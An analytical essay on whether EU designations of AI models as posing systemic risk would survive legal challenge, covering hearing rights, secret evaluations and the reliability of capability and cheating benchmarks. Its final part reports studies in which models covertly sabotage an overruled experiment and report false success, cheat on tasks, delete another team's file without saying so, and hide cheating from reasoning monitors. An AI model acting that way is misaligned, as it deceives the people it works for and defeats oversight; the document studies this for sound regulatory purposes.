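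A provider could also rely on Article 94 of the Act (Mishcon, *Article 94*), which applies Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation (Regulation 2019/1020) to providers of general-purpose models, with the necessary adjustments. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before taking it. The provider has a good case, because the wording of Article 94 doesn't restrict it to supervision and enforcement. The Commission might still object that Article 94 is in the part of the Act on those subjects, while designation is in an earlier chapter.

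The provider has a right to be heard even if it loses that point. In *Sopropé* (C-349/07, 2008), a dispute over customs duties, the Court of Justice held that authorities must hear people before adopting a decision that significantly affects them, even if the legislation does not require it. They must also allow enough time for a useful reply. Ten working days may be enough to comment on a few benchmark scores but not to rerun several hundred tests with an AI agent. The Commission would be sensible to give at least the 21 days it allows in fining cases.

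Article 18 allows an authority to act first and hear the company afterwards in urgent cases. That exception would rarely suit a designation, because a designation does not itself stop a dangerous model.

### The provider must be able to check the method

The right to be heard is of little use if the provider learns only that its model "performed at the level of the leading models". The provider needs to know which version the evaluators tested, what tasks they set, which tools the model had, how they scored the answers and which results the Commission intends to rely on.

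*Commission v United Parcel Service* (C-265/17 P, 2019) is a useful precedent because it concerned a technical method. The Commission had blocked the delivery company UPS from buying a rival, TNT, relying partly on a statistical model that predicted the effect on prices. It had discussed earlier versions with UPS, but then changed the model considerably and did not show UPS the final version, which it had finished more than two months before the decision. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the decision, rejecting the Commission's argument that its need to work quickly justified withholding the final model.

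AI evaluators change their methods just as readily. They might discuss a first round of results with the provider, then replace the scoring program, give the model a web browser and run the tests again. If the model's success rate rises from 35% to 60% and the Commission relies on the 60%, it has to let the provider comment on the new setup.

A designation also involves a comparison with other companies' models, so the file may contain rivals' unpublished results. The provider cannot contest equivalence if those results are secret. The provider's outside experts could examine the full data under terms like those in the 2026 regulation, or the Commission could run the same test on publicly available models and disclose everything.

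### Reasons

The decision itself must give reasons, so that the provider can see why the Commission designated its model and the judges can review the decision. Arguments that first appear in court come too late, as the Marketplace ruling against the Commission showed.

The Commission does not have to answer every point in a provider's submission, but it should deal with those that could change the result. If the provider argued that evaluators had accidentally given the model the answers to a third of the tasks, the Commission would have to explain why this was wrong or why the remaining two-thirds were enough. It should also state which Annex XIII criteria it relied on and how the results led to a finding of equivalence. Secrecy affects how much detail it can publish, but the provider's version can contain more than the public one.

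### Tests that have to stay secret

Evaluators have good reasons not to disclose everything. If a provider obtains the questions, it can train a model to answer them, and the next score will no longer measure general ability. Details of a biological test could help somebody make a weapon, and the transcript of a successful cyber test might reveal an unfixed flaw. But sharing much of this material with three outside experts would be less dangerous than publishing it online, so the need for secrecy depends on who would receive it.

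| Material | Reason to withhold it | What the provider would probably still need |
|---|---|---|
| Questions reserved for future tests | Providers could train models on them | Sample questions, the scoring method and full access for outside experts |
| Dangerous biological or cyber details | Someone could misuse them | The scores, the skills tested and expert access on secure premises |
| Rivals' unpublished results | They are business secrets | Anonymous scores and proof that the test conditions were comparable |
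| A whistleblower's identity | The employer might retaliate | The substance of the allegation and the evidence that confirms it |
| The scientific panel's internal drafts | Members need to discuss freely | The final alert and the evidence cited in it |

The first two rows could be combined with a sampling rule. If a test has 400 questions, the Commission might pick 40 at random, disclose those that are safe to release, and not use them again. The sample needs to be random because a provider would rightly distrust 40 questions that the evaluators had chosen.

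### *Kadi II* and the price of secrecy

The leading judgment on secret evidence is *Commission v Kadi* (C-584/10 P, 2013), a terrorism case known as *Kadi II*. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a UN Security Council committee had listed him as linked to al-Qaeda. The Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The Commission then sent him a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his comments and kept the freeze in place. In *Kadi II*, the Court upheld the annulment of that decision. One allegation was too vague for him to answer. Most of the others were specific enough, but he denied them, and the EU institutions produced no evidence for them.

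The Court held that security or international relations may justify keeping material from the person concerned, but not from the judges, who must decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is unjustified and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, the judges must ignore it. If the secrecy is justified, they look for a compromise, such as a summary, and consider how far the person's inability to reply makes the evidence less reliable. One sufficiently detailed and well-supported reason can be enough to uphold a decision.

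A designation is much less drastic than an asset freeze, so a court might tolerate somewhat more secrecy in practice. But the Court based its approach on the general rights to a defence and to effective judicial protection, which a provider also has. If the Commission relied on a secret test about weapons, it would have to be ready to show the judges the questions, the answers and the scoring, not just report that the model had passed. Since the provider could not point out flaws in the questions, the judges might give the test less weight than an open one.

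The General Court's Rules of Procedure put this into practice in two ways. The first, Article 103, covers ordinary confidential information, including business secrets. The judges examine the material and weigh its confidentiality against the other side's right to respond. They can disclose it subject to undertakings, for instance that only certain people will read it, or they can order a summary. They may not base their judgment on anything the other side has not had a chance to see, so if the provider gets only a summary, the Commission can rely only on the summary of that material.

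Article 105 covers material that affects the security of the EU or its member states, or their international relations. The judges may exceptionally rely on such material without the other party having seen it, if it is essential and they go no further than strictly necessary. They must take into account that the party could not comment on it. Instructions for spreading a pathogen could plausibly fall under Article 105. Programming puzzles that the Commission wants to reuse next year would not, because disclosing them would spoil the benchmark without threatening security.

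The Commission would therefore do better to base a designation on tests it can disclose, at least to outside experts, and use secret tests as supporting evidence.

### When does a procedural fault lead to annulment?

Most procedural faults lead to annulment only if they could have affected the outcome. This is fairly easy to show when the fault concerns the right to be heard. In the UPS case, the company only had to show that seeing the final model might have given it even a slight chance of defending itself better, not that the Commission would have decided differently. An AI provider could meet this test by showing that the undisclosed scoring program had counted harmless answers as successful attacks. It would probably fail if the Commission had withheld a single transcript that repeated 20 others.

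The effect of withholding a document depends on which side it helps, as the Court of Justice explained in *Aalborg Portland* (C-204/00 P, 2004), a case about a cement cartel. If the Commission relied on an undisclosed document against a company, judges exclude it and ask whether the remaining evidence is enough. If the document would have helped the company, the company only has to show that it could have been useful to its defence. So if the AI Office withheld a second evaluation in which the model did badly, the designation would be in serious danger.

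Inadequate reasons are a separate ground for annulment, and judges can raise this even if the provider does not. Failing to consult the AI Board before an evaluation could also be serious, because EU courts generally treat compulsory consultation as an essential procedural requirement. But that failure would affect the evaluation first, and the designation might survive if other evidence supported it.

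If the Commission designates the model again after an annulment, it must judge the model on the facts at the time of the new decision. By then the model may be far behind the leading ones, and the Commission might no longer be able to show equivalent capabilities.

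## Would tests of dangerous capabilities hold up?

Once the Commission has obtained its test results lawfully and let the provider comment on them, the provider's experts will challenge the tests themselves. A capability test gives a model tasks with checkable answers and counts how many it solves. Because Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalence with the most advanced models, a score means little without those models' scores on the same tasks. The Commission would therefore compare a contested smaller model's score with published results for leading models.

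### How the tests work

Many biology tests are written exams. Each of the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of a model released in September, 36 virologists averaged 22.1% and Astra scored 55.8%. In April, SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, had examined an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. That was better than every expert who took the test, although experts often answered only some of the questions.

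Tests of hacking ability are more practical. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with the source code and the patch for each flaw. Grading software checks how far the model gets, from triggering the flaw to running code of its own. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security lab Irregular, uses real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

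The best-known measure of autonomous work is the "time horizon" used by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of four hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, not that it can work for four hours without help. OpenAI also tests models on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, or 32 of the 41.

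### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

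Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given no protocol and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

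The AI group did have somewhat higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (69% against 55%). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

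### What a high biology score proves

A provider would contrast this trial with the exam results. The models that participants used were among the best on written biology tests but did not significantly help beginners finish the core work. A designation would therefore have a gap in its reasoning if it relied on a 55% exam score to show that a model could help somebody make a weapon.

The Commission could point out that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished the core tasks. The participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

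Evidence from other studies is mixed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an experiment in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as beginners with only the internet, though the tasks were done at a computer. It also cites an analysis arguing that people overstate how much a lack of hands-on skill holds beginners back.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study by Amazon and outside specialists. In it, 527 participants with limited scientific training wrote plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. They judged the model's instructions to be of expert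 standard in 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans, but the AI-assisted biological plans were not materially better than those written without the model. The researchers found a material gain only for radiological attacks. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are predictions of how well they would work.

A court would not try to settle this debate, and may not need to when reviewing a designation, because Article 51(1)(b) concerns equivalent capabilities, not proof that beginners can use them. If the contested model does as well on the virology exam as the leading models, that is reasonable evidence that its knowledge of practical virology matches theirs. The laboratory trial weakens the Commission's case mainly if the Commission claims more than equivalent knowledge in its decision.

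### What the Code of Practice demands

The safety chapter of the code of practice contains the closest thing to an agreed standard for these tests. Appendix 3, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the results are accurate in the test setting, for instance because the sample is large enough, the test questions were not in the training data and somebody has inspected the transcripts.
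- **External validity:** the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, so evaluators should document how the two settings differ.
- **Reproducibility:** others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Evaluators must also use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means prompts, tools, computing time and extra training that bring out the model's full ability. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant criminals could achieve. The teams need suitable expertise and enough access, and the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026. That may be enough to run existing exams, but it leaves little time to investigate odd results.

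Since the Code is voluntary, a breach by the Commission's own evaluators would not automatically make a designation unlawful. But according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate. The Commission would find it awkward to defend a test that fell below a standard it had approved for companies. Some details are also unsettled, including what access evaluators embedded in AI companies should have. The AI Office will hold a workshop on that question in January 2027, and the Commission is still collecting proposals for it.

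### Does the test measure what it claims?

The provider's experts would first look for a mismatch between the test and the conclusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another AI model with high biology scores, describes the virology exam as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". A decision that ignored this distinction would fail the last *Tetra Laval* question, whether the evidence can support the conclusion, and would lack the comprehensible link between the two that *Artegodan* requires.

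Sometimes the scoring is unreliable. In one of OpenAI's tests, models designed DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to certain proteins, and another computer model judged how well they would bind, without laboratory testing. A high score might therefore show only that the tested model had learned to exploit the scoring model's mistakes, and OpenAI has retired the test. OpenAI also found that the public grader for a hacking test could not reliably tell which flaw a model had exploited, and added a second check.

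The Commission can avoid most of this trouble by stating its finding narrowly, for example that the model "matches the leading models in troubleshooting virology experiments". But a narrower finding makes it easier for the provider to argue that one skill does not amount to equivalent capabilities, and Recital 111 favours tests that predict general ability. Several narrow findings in different fields would be safer than one broad claim based on a single exam.

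### Leaked questions

If a model's training data included the test questions, its score may reflect memorization. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort setting, but OpenAI believes contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but got full marks by using a different flaw that it recalled from a later year.

Clues can also leak through the test software. In a protein test, the model had to find out which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some early versions of Astra worked out that only one was correct, because the name of a setting in the software contained "single_true".

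A contaminated score fails the first *Tetra Laval* question, whether the evidence is accurate and reliable. If the Commission knew about the contamination and did not deal with it, the provider could also cite *Bilbaína* and the titanium dioxide ruling. The Commission lost both cases because a known factor had not been taken into account.

The remedy is to use new questions. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. A court could rely on that result far more confidently than on the 100%. The Commission could also ask the provider whether the old questions were in its training data, since only the provider can easily check.

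### Refusals and uneven effort

A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question gets no marks, even if it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore publishes a second score that counts refusals as successes. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% (38 questions) to 90% (54 questions). The threshold was 80%, so whether Astra reached it depended on how refusals were counted.

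Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this step reflects a preference for overstating a capability over missing one, so it is not purely technical. That is right, and it matters more for the Commission than for OpenAI. A company may assume as a precaution that its model is dangerous and add safeguards, as OpenAI does when it treats Astra as "High" risk in biology while accepting that more laboratory studies might change its view. Under Article 52(4), however, the Commission has to show that the model has the capability, which 16 unanswered questions do not do.

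SecureBio excludes refusals instead, which can distort comparisons. On its exam about dangerous human pathogens, the older Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the exam, so its score is weak evidence of how it would have done on the questions it refused. The best solution is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI uses such versions in its tests for the most serious biological risks.

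The provider's experts should check how much effort the evaluators put into each model. If the evaluators spent three weeks improving the prompts for the contested model but took the leading model's score from an old report, the two could look equivalent only because nobody had brought out the leading model's full ability. Unequal numbers of attempts can also distort the comparison. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so a best-of-five score for one model is not comparable with a single-attempt score for another. Developers also elicit capabilities differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's requirements.

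A decision that relied on such an uneven comparison would fail the completeness test in *Tetra Laval*, because it would lack information needed to assess equivalence.

### Small samples

Some tests are very small. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks with many steps, has ten challenges. Astra solved nine of them at least once and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, so the difference of 30 percentage points comes from only three challenges.

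Even a large number of tasks can be misleading if they resemble each other. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Its 262 tasks come from only 19 programs. A model that can work out what one program does will probably solve many of the tasks based on it, so the effective sample size is between 19 and 262.

Repeating a test does not solve this problem. SecureBio ran its virology exam at least ten times and reported GPT-5.5's score as 52.0%, give or take 0.3 points. That margin evidently describes how much the model's answers varied between runs. If the 322 questions are meant to represent practical virology as a whole, the margin is up to about 5.5 points.

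The provider would also ask how many tests the Commission ran before it found one that supported designation. If evaluators run 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison when they made several. The Commission should disclose all its tests, including those on which the model did badly.

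A small sample does not automatically make evidence unlawful, and judges will not set a minimum number of tasks. But if a decision treated a three-task difference as firm, they would again ask whether the evidence can support the conclusion.

### Results that have aged

Test results can be out of date by the time the Commission adopts its decision. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so in December 2026 it gives a court little evidence about the newest ones. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon retrained its model and added filters after the radiological result, and that the model then no longer exceeded the threshold. If the Commission had relied on the original result, it would have had to explain why that result still mattered. It failed to give that kind of explanation for Facebook Marketplace.

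The methods change too. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. The Commission therefore cannot compare a contested model's new score with a leading model's old one.

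Tests also become too easy. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the leading model and the contested model both exceed that limit, the test does not show whether they are equally capable. This is a particular problem for designation because the Commission has to compare models at the top of the scale, where old tests are least informative. A decision based on a test that has been superseded or has become too easy would be vulnerable to challenge on the accuracy and completeness of its evidence.

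### Does 58% match 62%?

Suppose a leading model solves 62% of 200 hacking tasks and the contested model solves 58%. If each model had its own random sample of tasks, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed 4-point gap, from 13.6 points behind the leading model to 5.6 points ahead of it, so the test does not establish whether the contested model matches the leading one.

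With 2,000 tasks for each model and the same scores, the interval runs from about 7 points behind to 1 point behind, so the contested model is slightly weaker.

The provider would say that a weaker model does not "match or exceed" a stronger one. The Commission would reply that Article 51(1)(b) requires only "equivalent" capabilities, and that the Act refers to the most advanced models in the plural. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of their statement. That assumption does not bind a court, but so many providers could hardly all match the most capable model. The judges would decide whether the Act allows any shortfall. If it does, the Commission has some discretion over how large the shortfall can be.

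It should fix that size before it sees the results. Medical researchers testing whether a new drug is about as good as an established one first decide how much worse it could be and still count as equivalent. A bigger test would almost always find some small difference, and without such a margin nobody could say whether it mattered.

The evaluators can also get a more precise answer by giving both models the same tasks. Some tasks are harder than others for every model, and comparing the models task by task removes much of this variation. Suppose both models solve 106 of the 200 tasks, only the leading model solves 18, only the contested model solves 10, and neither solves the other 66. The scores are still 62% and 58%. The difference depends only on the 28 tasks where the results differ, and its standard error is √(28 − 8²/200) / 200, or about 2.6 points. The interval for the contested model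 shrinks to between 9.2 points behind and 1.2 points ahead. The gain in precision would be smaller if the two models tended to succeed at different tasks.

The table shows whether the contested model counts as equivalent under three possible margins. The last row has the same pattern of successes as the example with 200 shared tasks.

| Test | 95% interval for the difference | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 6 points | Margin of 10 points |
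|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate tasks for each model | −13.6 to +5.6 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 200 shared tasks | −9.2 to +1.2 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| 2,000 separate tasks for each model | −7.0 to −1.0 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| 2,000 shared tasks | −5.6 to −2.4 | No | Yes | Yes |

With 2,000 shared tasks, the contested model counts as equivalent if the margin is 6 points but not if it is 2. If the Commission chose the margin after seeing the interval, it could choose the outcome, and the provider would say so in court. The Commission also needs a reason for the margin it chooses. A margin of 6 points might be defensible if, for instance, the models it already treats as leading differ by that much among themselves.

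The Code offers limited help. It lets a provider treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one if the new model's scores are no higher "within a negligible margin of error", but does not give a figure for that margin. It also requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty, which counts against the provider because the provider is seeking an exemption. Under Article 52(4), an unclear result should count against the Commission instead.

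### The findings that are hardest to attack

A working attack on a target the model has never seen is the best capability evidence the Commission could have. An expert can rerun the attack to see whether it works, so the judges do not have to trust a score. The model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody knew about. If the leading models attempted the same targets under the same conditions, the Commission can also compare the model with them.

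Even this evidence can appear inconsistent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited serious flaws in a range of real systems, but not in fully hardened ones. OpenAI's own experts report successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The reports may well be compatible, because the targets differed and OpenAI let the model use up to 64 helper agents. But if the Commission cited only the more alarming report, the provider could fairly question whether the evidence was consistent.

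Time horizons are useful for showing that a model is far behind the leaders, but less useful for showing that it has caught up. Written biology exams are good evidence of what a model knows, but only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Trials with people come closest to measuring real-world danger, but they are slow, and their results depend on the participants' skills as well as the model's. They would be more useful for explaining why a capability matters than for proving that one model's capabilities are equivalent to another's.

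Successes are also much stronger evidence than failures. A model that breaks into a system once under proper conditions has shown that it can. When a model fails, the evaluators may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a bad prompt, or it may have recognised the test and held back. OpenAI therefore calls its results "a lower bound" on what its models can do.

Poor elicitation of the contested model therefore usually helps the provider. The score comes out too low, so the Commission either does not designate the model or has to defend the designation with weaker evidence. The provider has no reason to complain about this in court, since it would be arguing that its model is more capable than the Commission thought. But if the provider notifies a model above the compute threshold and claims an exception on the basis of low scores, it has to show that its evaluators made a serious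 effort to get higher ones.

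## Would evidence of misaligned behaviour hold up?

A single lie does not show how often a model will lie, or in what circumstances. The setting in which evaluators observed the behaviour therefore matters much more for evidence of propensity than for evidence of capability. Even if a court admits evidence of propensity only to support a finding about capability, the provider will insist that it meet the *Tetra Laval* test.

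The evidence comes from scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, rates of cheating on ordinary tasks, models' written reasoning, and real incidents.

### Constructed scenarios

Researchers can invent a situation in which a model has a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this with models from six developers. In one scenario, the model works as a research assistant at an AI company. The team is about to train another model in a way that would weaken that model's ability to report on its own internal states. The assistant has objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it.

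In the run the researchers describe in most detail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that the training removed nothing, then reported a routine success. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another model, GPT-5.5, sorted the transcripts by outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, intervened covertly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interventions, in which the model blocked or changed the experiment but told the team, were much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 intervened openly in 13 of its 20 runs.

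This is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro will sometimes deceive the people it works for, at least in a simulated workplace, but poor evidence of how often. With 11 cases in 20 runs, the 95% interval extends from 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario mainly against two models, one of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model's low rate might only mean that they had not found a version of the scenario that would produce the behaviour in it. If the Commission wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro "sabotages its operators in 55% of cases", the evidence could not support that conclusion.

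Google could raise two further objections. The first is that two of the five researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor, which a court would treat as relevant to the study's reliability. Google's ability to check the published transcripts partly addresses this. The second is that the researchers used Anthropic's rules for Claude as a point of reference, because Google has not published a detailed account of how Gemini should behave. The choice of standard hardly matters for secret sabotage, which no developer wants. It matters more for open interventions, and for a scenario about a company founder who hides a $35,000 payment from investors. GPT-5.5 helped the founder in one run and, in another, warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. The researchers regard both as failures, but not everyone would agree about the second.

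### Cheating rates

Evaluators can also give models ordinary tasks and count how often the models cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, does this for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

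The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, the model had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

Such tests avoid some of the problems of constructed scenarios. The tasks are mundane, and because every model is given the same ones, the Commission could compare a contested model with the leading models. Gray Swan keeps the questions private, so the Commission would have to arrange access for the provider's outside experts.

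A cheating rate does not show how serious the cheating is, and deleting a colleague's file is much less serious than attacking a company. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports the view that minor cheating is a warning of serious misbehaviour. An Anthropic study from August, cited in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives this view some support. It found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But this finding is about models in general. To use it against a particular model, the Commission would need evidence that the same had happened in that model. Otherwise the decision would lack the "comprehensible link" that *Artegodan* requires.

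#### What counts as cheating, and under which instructions?

Evaluators define cheating differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, counts actions as cheating if they go outside the permitted scope of a task or if the rules explicitly prohibit them. Gray Swan's definition, as Faisal describes it, is broader and also covers reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. The two evaluators' cheating rates are therefore not comparable.

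*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the Institute tested on hacking tasks cheated without being prompted to, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Instructions greatly affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when the wording was stricter.

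So a model's cheating rate varies with the instructions it is given. A provider whose customers normally give strict instructions could fairly object to a rate measured without such instructions. The Commission could reply that many customers don't give them, but it would need some evidence of how people use the model.

Providers could use the same study to dispute evidence of capability. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks under the basic instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating. If the Commission relied on raw pass rates to show equivalent hacking ability, a provider would have a good, if embarrassing, argument that its own model's cheating had inflated the score.

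#### Who decides that a model cheated?

Evaluators produce too many transcripts for people to read, so they usually have another AI model look for cheating. The UK AI Security Institute revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, the Institute treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

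False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating but also flags 1% of honest runs. If a model cheats in 8 of 1,000 runs, the monitor will correctly flag about 7 and wrongly flag about 10, so the reported rate will be about twice the true one. If the model cheats in 628 of 1,000 runs, the monitor will correctly flag about 565 and wrongly flag only about 4. A court could therefore trust a high rate more than a small difference between two low ones, unless people had checked the flagged transcripts.

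### How much are 1,000 runs worth?

Evaluators often repeat each scenario many times, which makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose a test runs 25 scenarios 40 times each, and a model cheats in 8% of the 1,000 runs. If every run were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000), or about 1.7 percentage points.

But runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. A model might cheat nearly every time in a scenario with an obvious loophole and never in the others. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, a model that cheats in one run has about a 36% chance of cheating in another run of that scenario, not 8%.

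To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 39 × 0.3, or 12.7, so the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 79 independent ones. The margin of error grows to about 6 points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%.

The 40 runs and the correlation of 0.3 are illustrative assumptions, not Gray Swan's figures. The table keeps the same correlation and cheating rate but changes the design.

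| Design | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 scenarios, 5 runs each | 125 | 57 | 7.1 points |
| 25 scenarios, 40 runs each | 1,000 | 79 | 6.0 points |
| 25 scenarios, 400 runs each | 10,000 | 83 | 5.8 points |
| 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 270 | 3.2 points |

Running the same scenarios ten times as often hardly reduces the margin of error, while using four times as many scenarios nearly halves it without any extra runs. The wider margin applies here because the Commission would want to draw conclusions about the model's behaviour in general, not just in 25 particular tests.

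The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% would exceed the margin of error under any reasonable assumption about correlation, but smaller gaps might not. According to InternetUA, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, about half as often as Gemini 4 Neon, a difference of 3.9 points. With 1,000 independent runs for each model, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.1 points. With the assumed correlation, it is about 7.4 points, more than the difference. Comparing the two models scenario by scenario would narrow the margin, but the Commission would have to do that analysis, and it could not do so from each model's average alone.

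### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can help to distinguish a deliberate act from a mistake. Before it altered the experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team, and concluded: "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." Written reasoning also helps to detect misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that an AI monitor could be far more effective at detecting cheating if it read a model's reasoning than if it saw only the model's actions and answers.

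However, training can change a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the model's reasoning as well as its results. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause.

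Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. About 89 of the first 100 would have appeared in its reasoning, but only 80 of the later 126. An investigator who relied on the reasoning would conclude that cheating had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter.

A developer can cause this problem without directly training the model's reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small experiments, describes penalising a model for mentioning in its final answer that it had cheated. The model then left the cheating out of its reasoning too.

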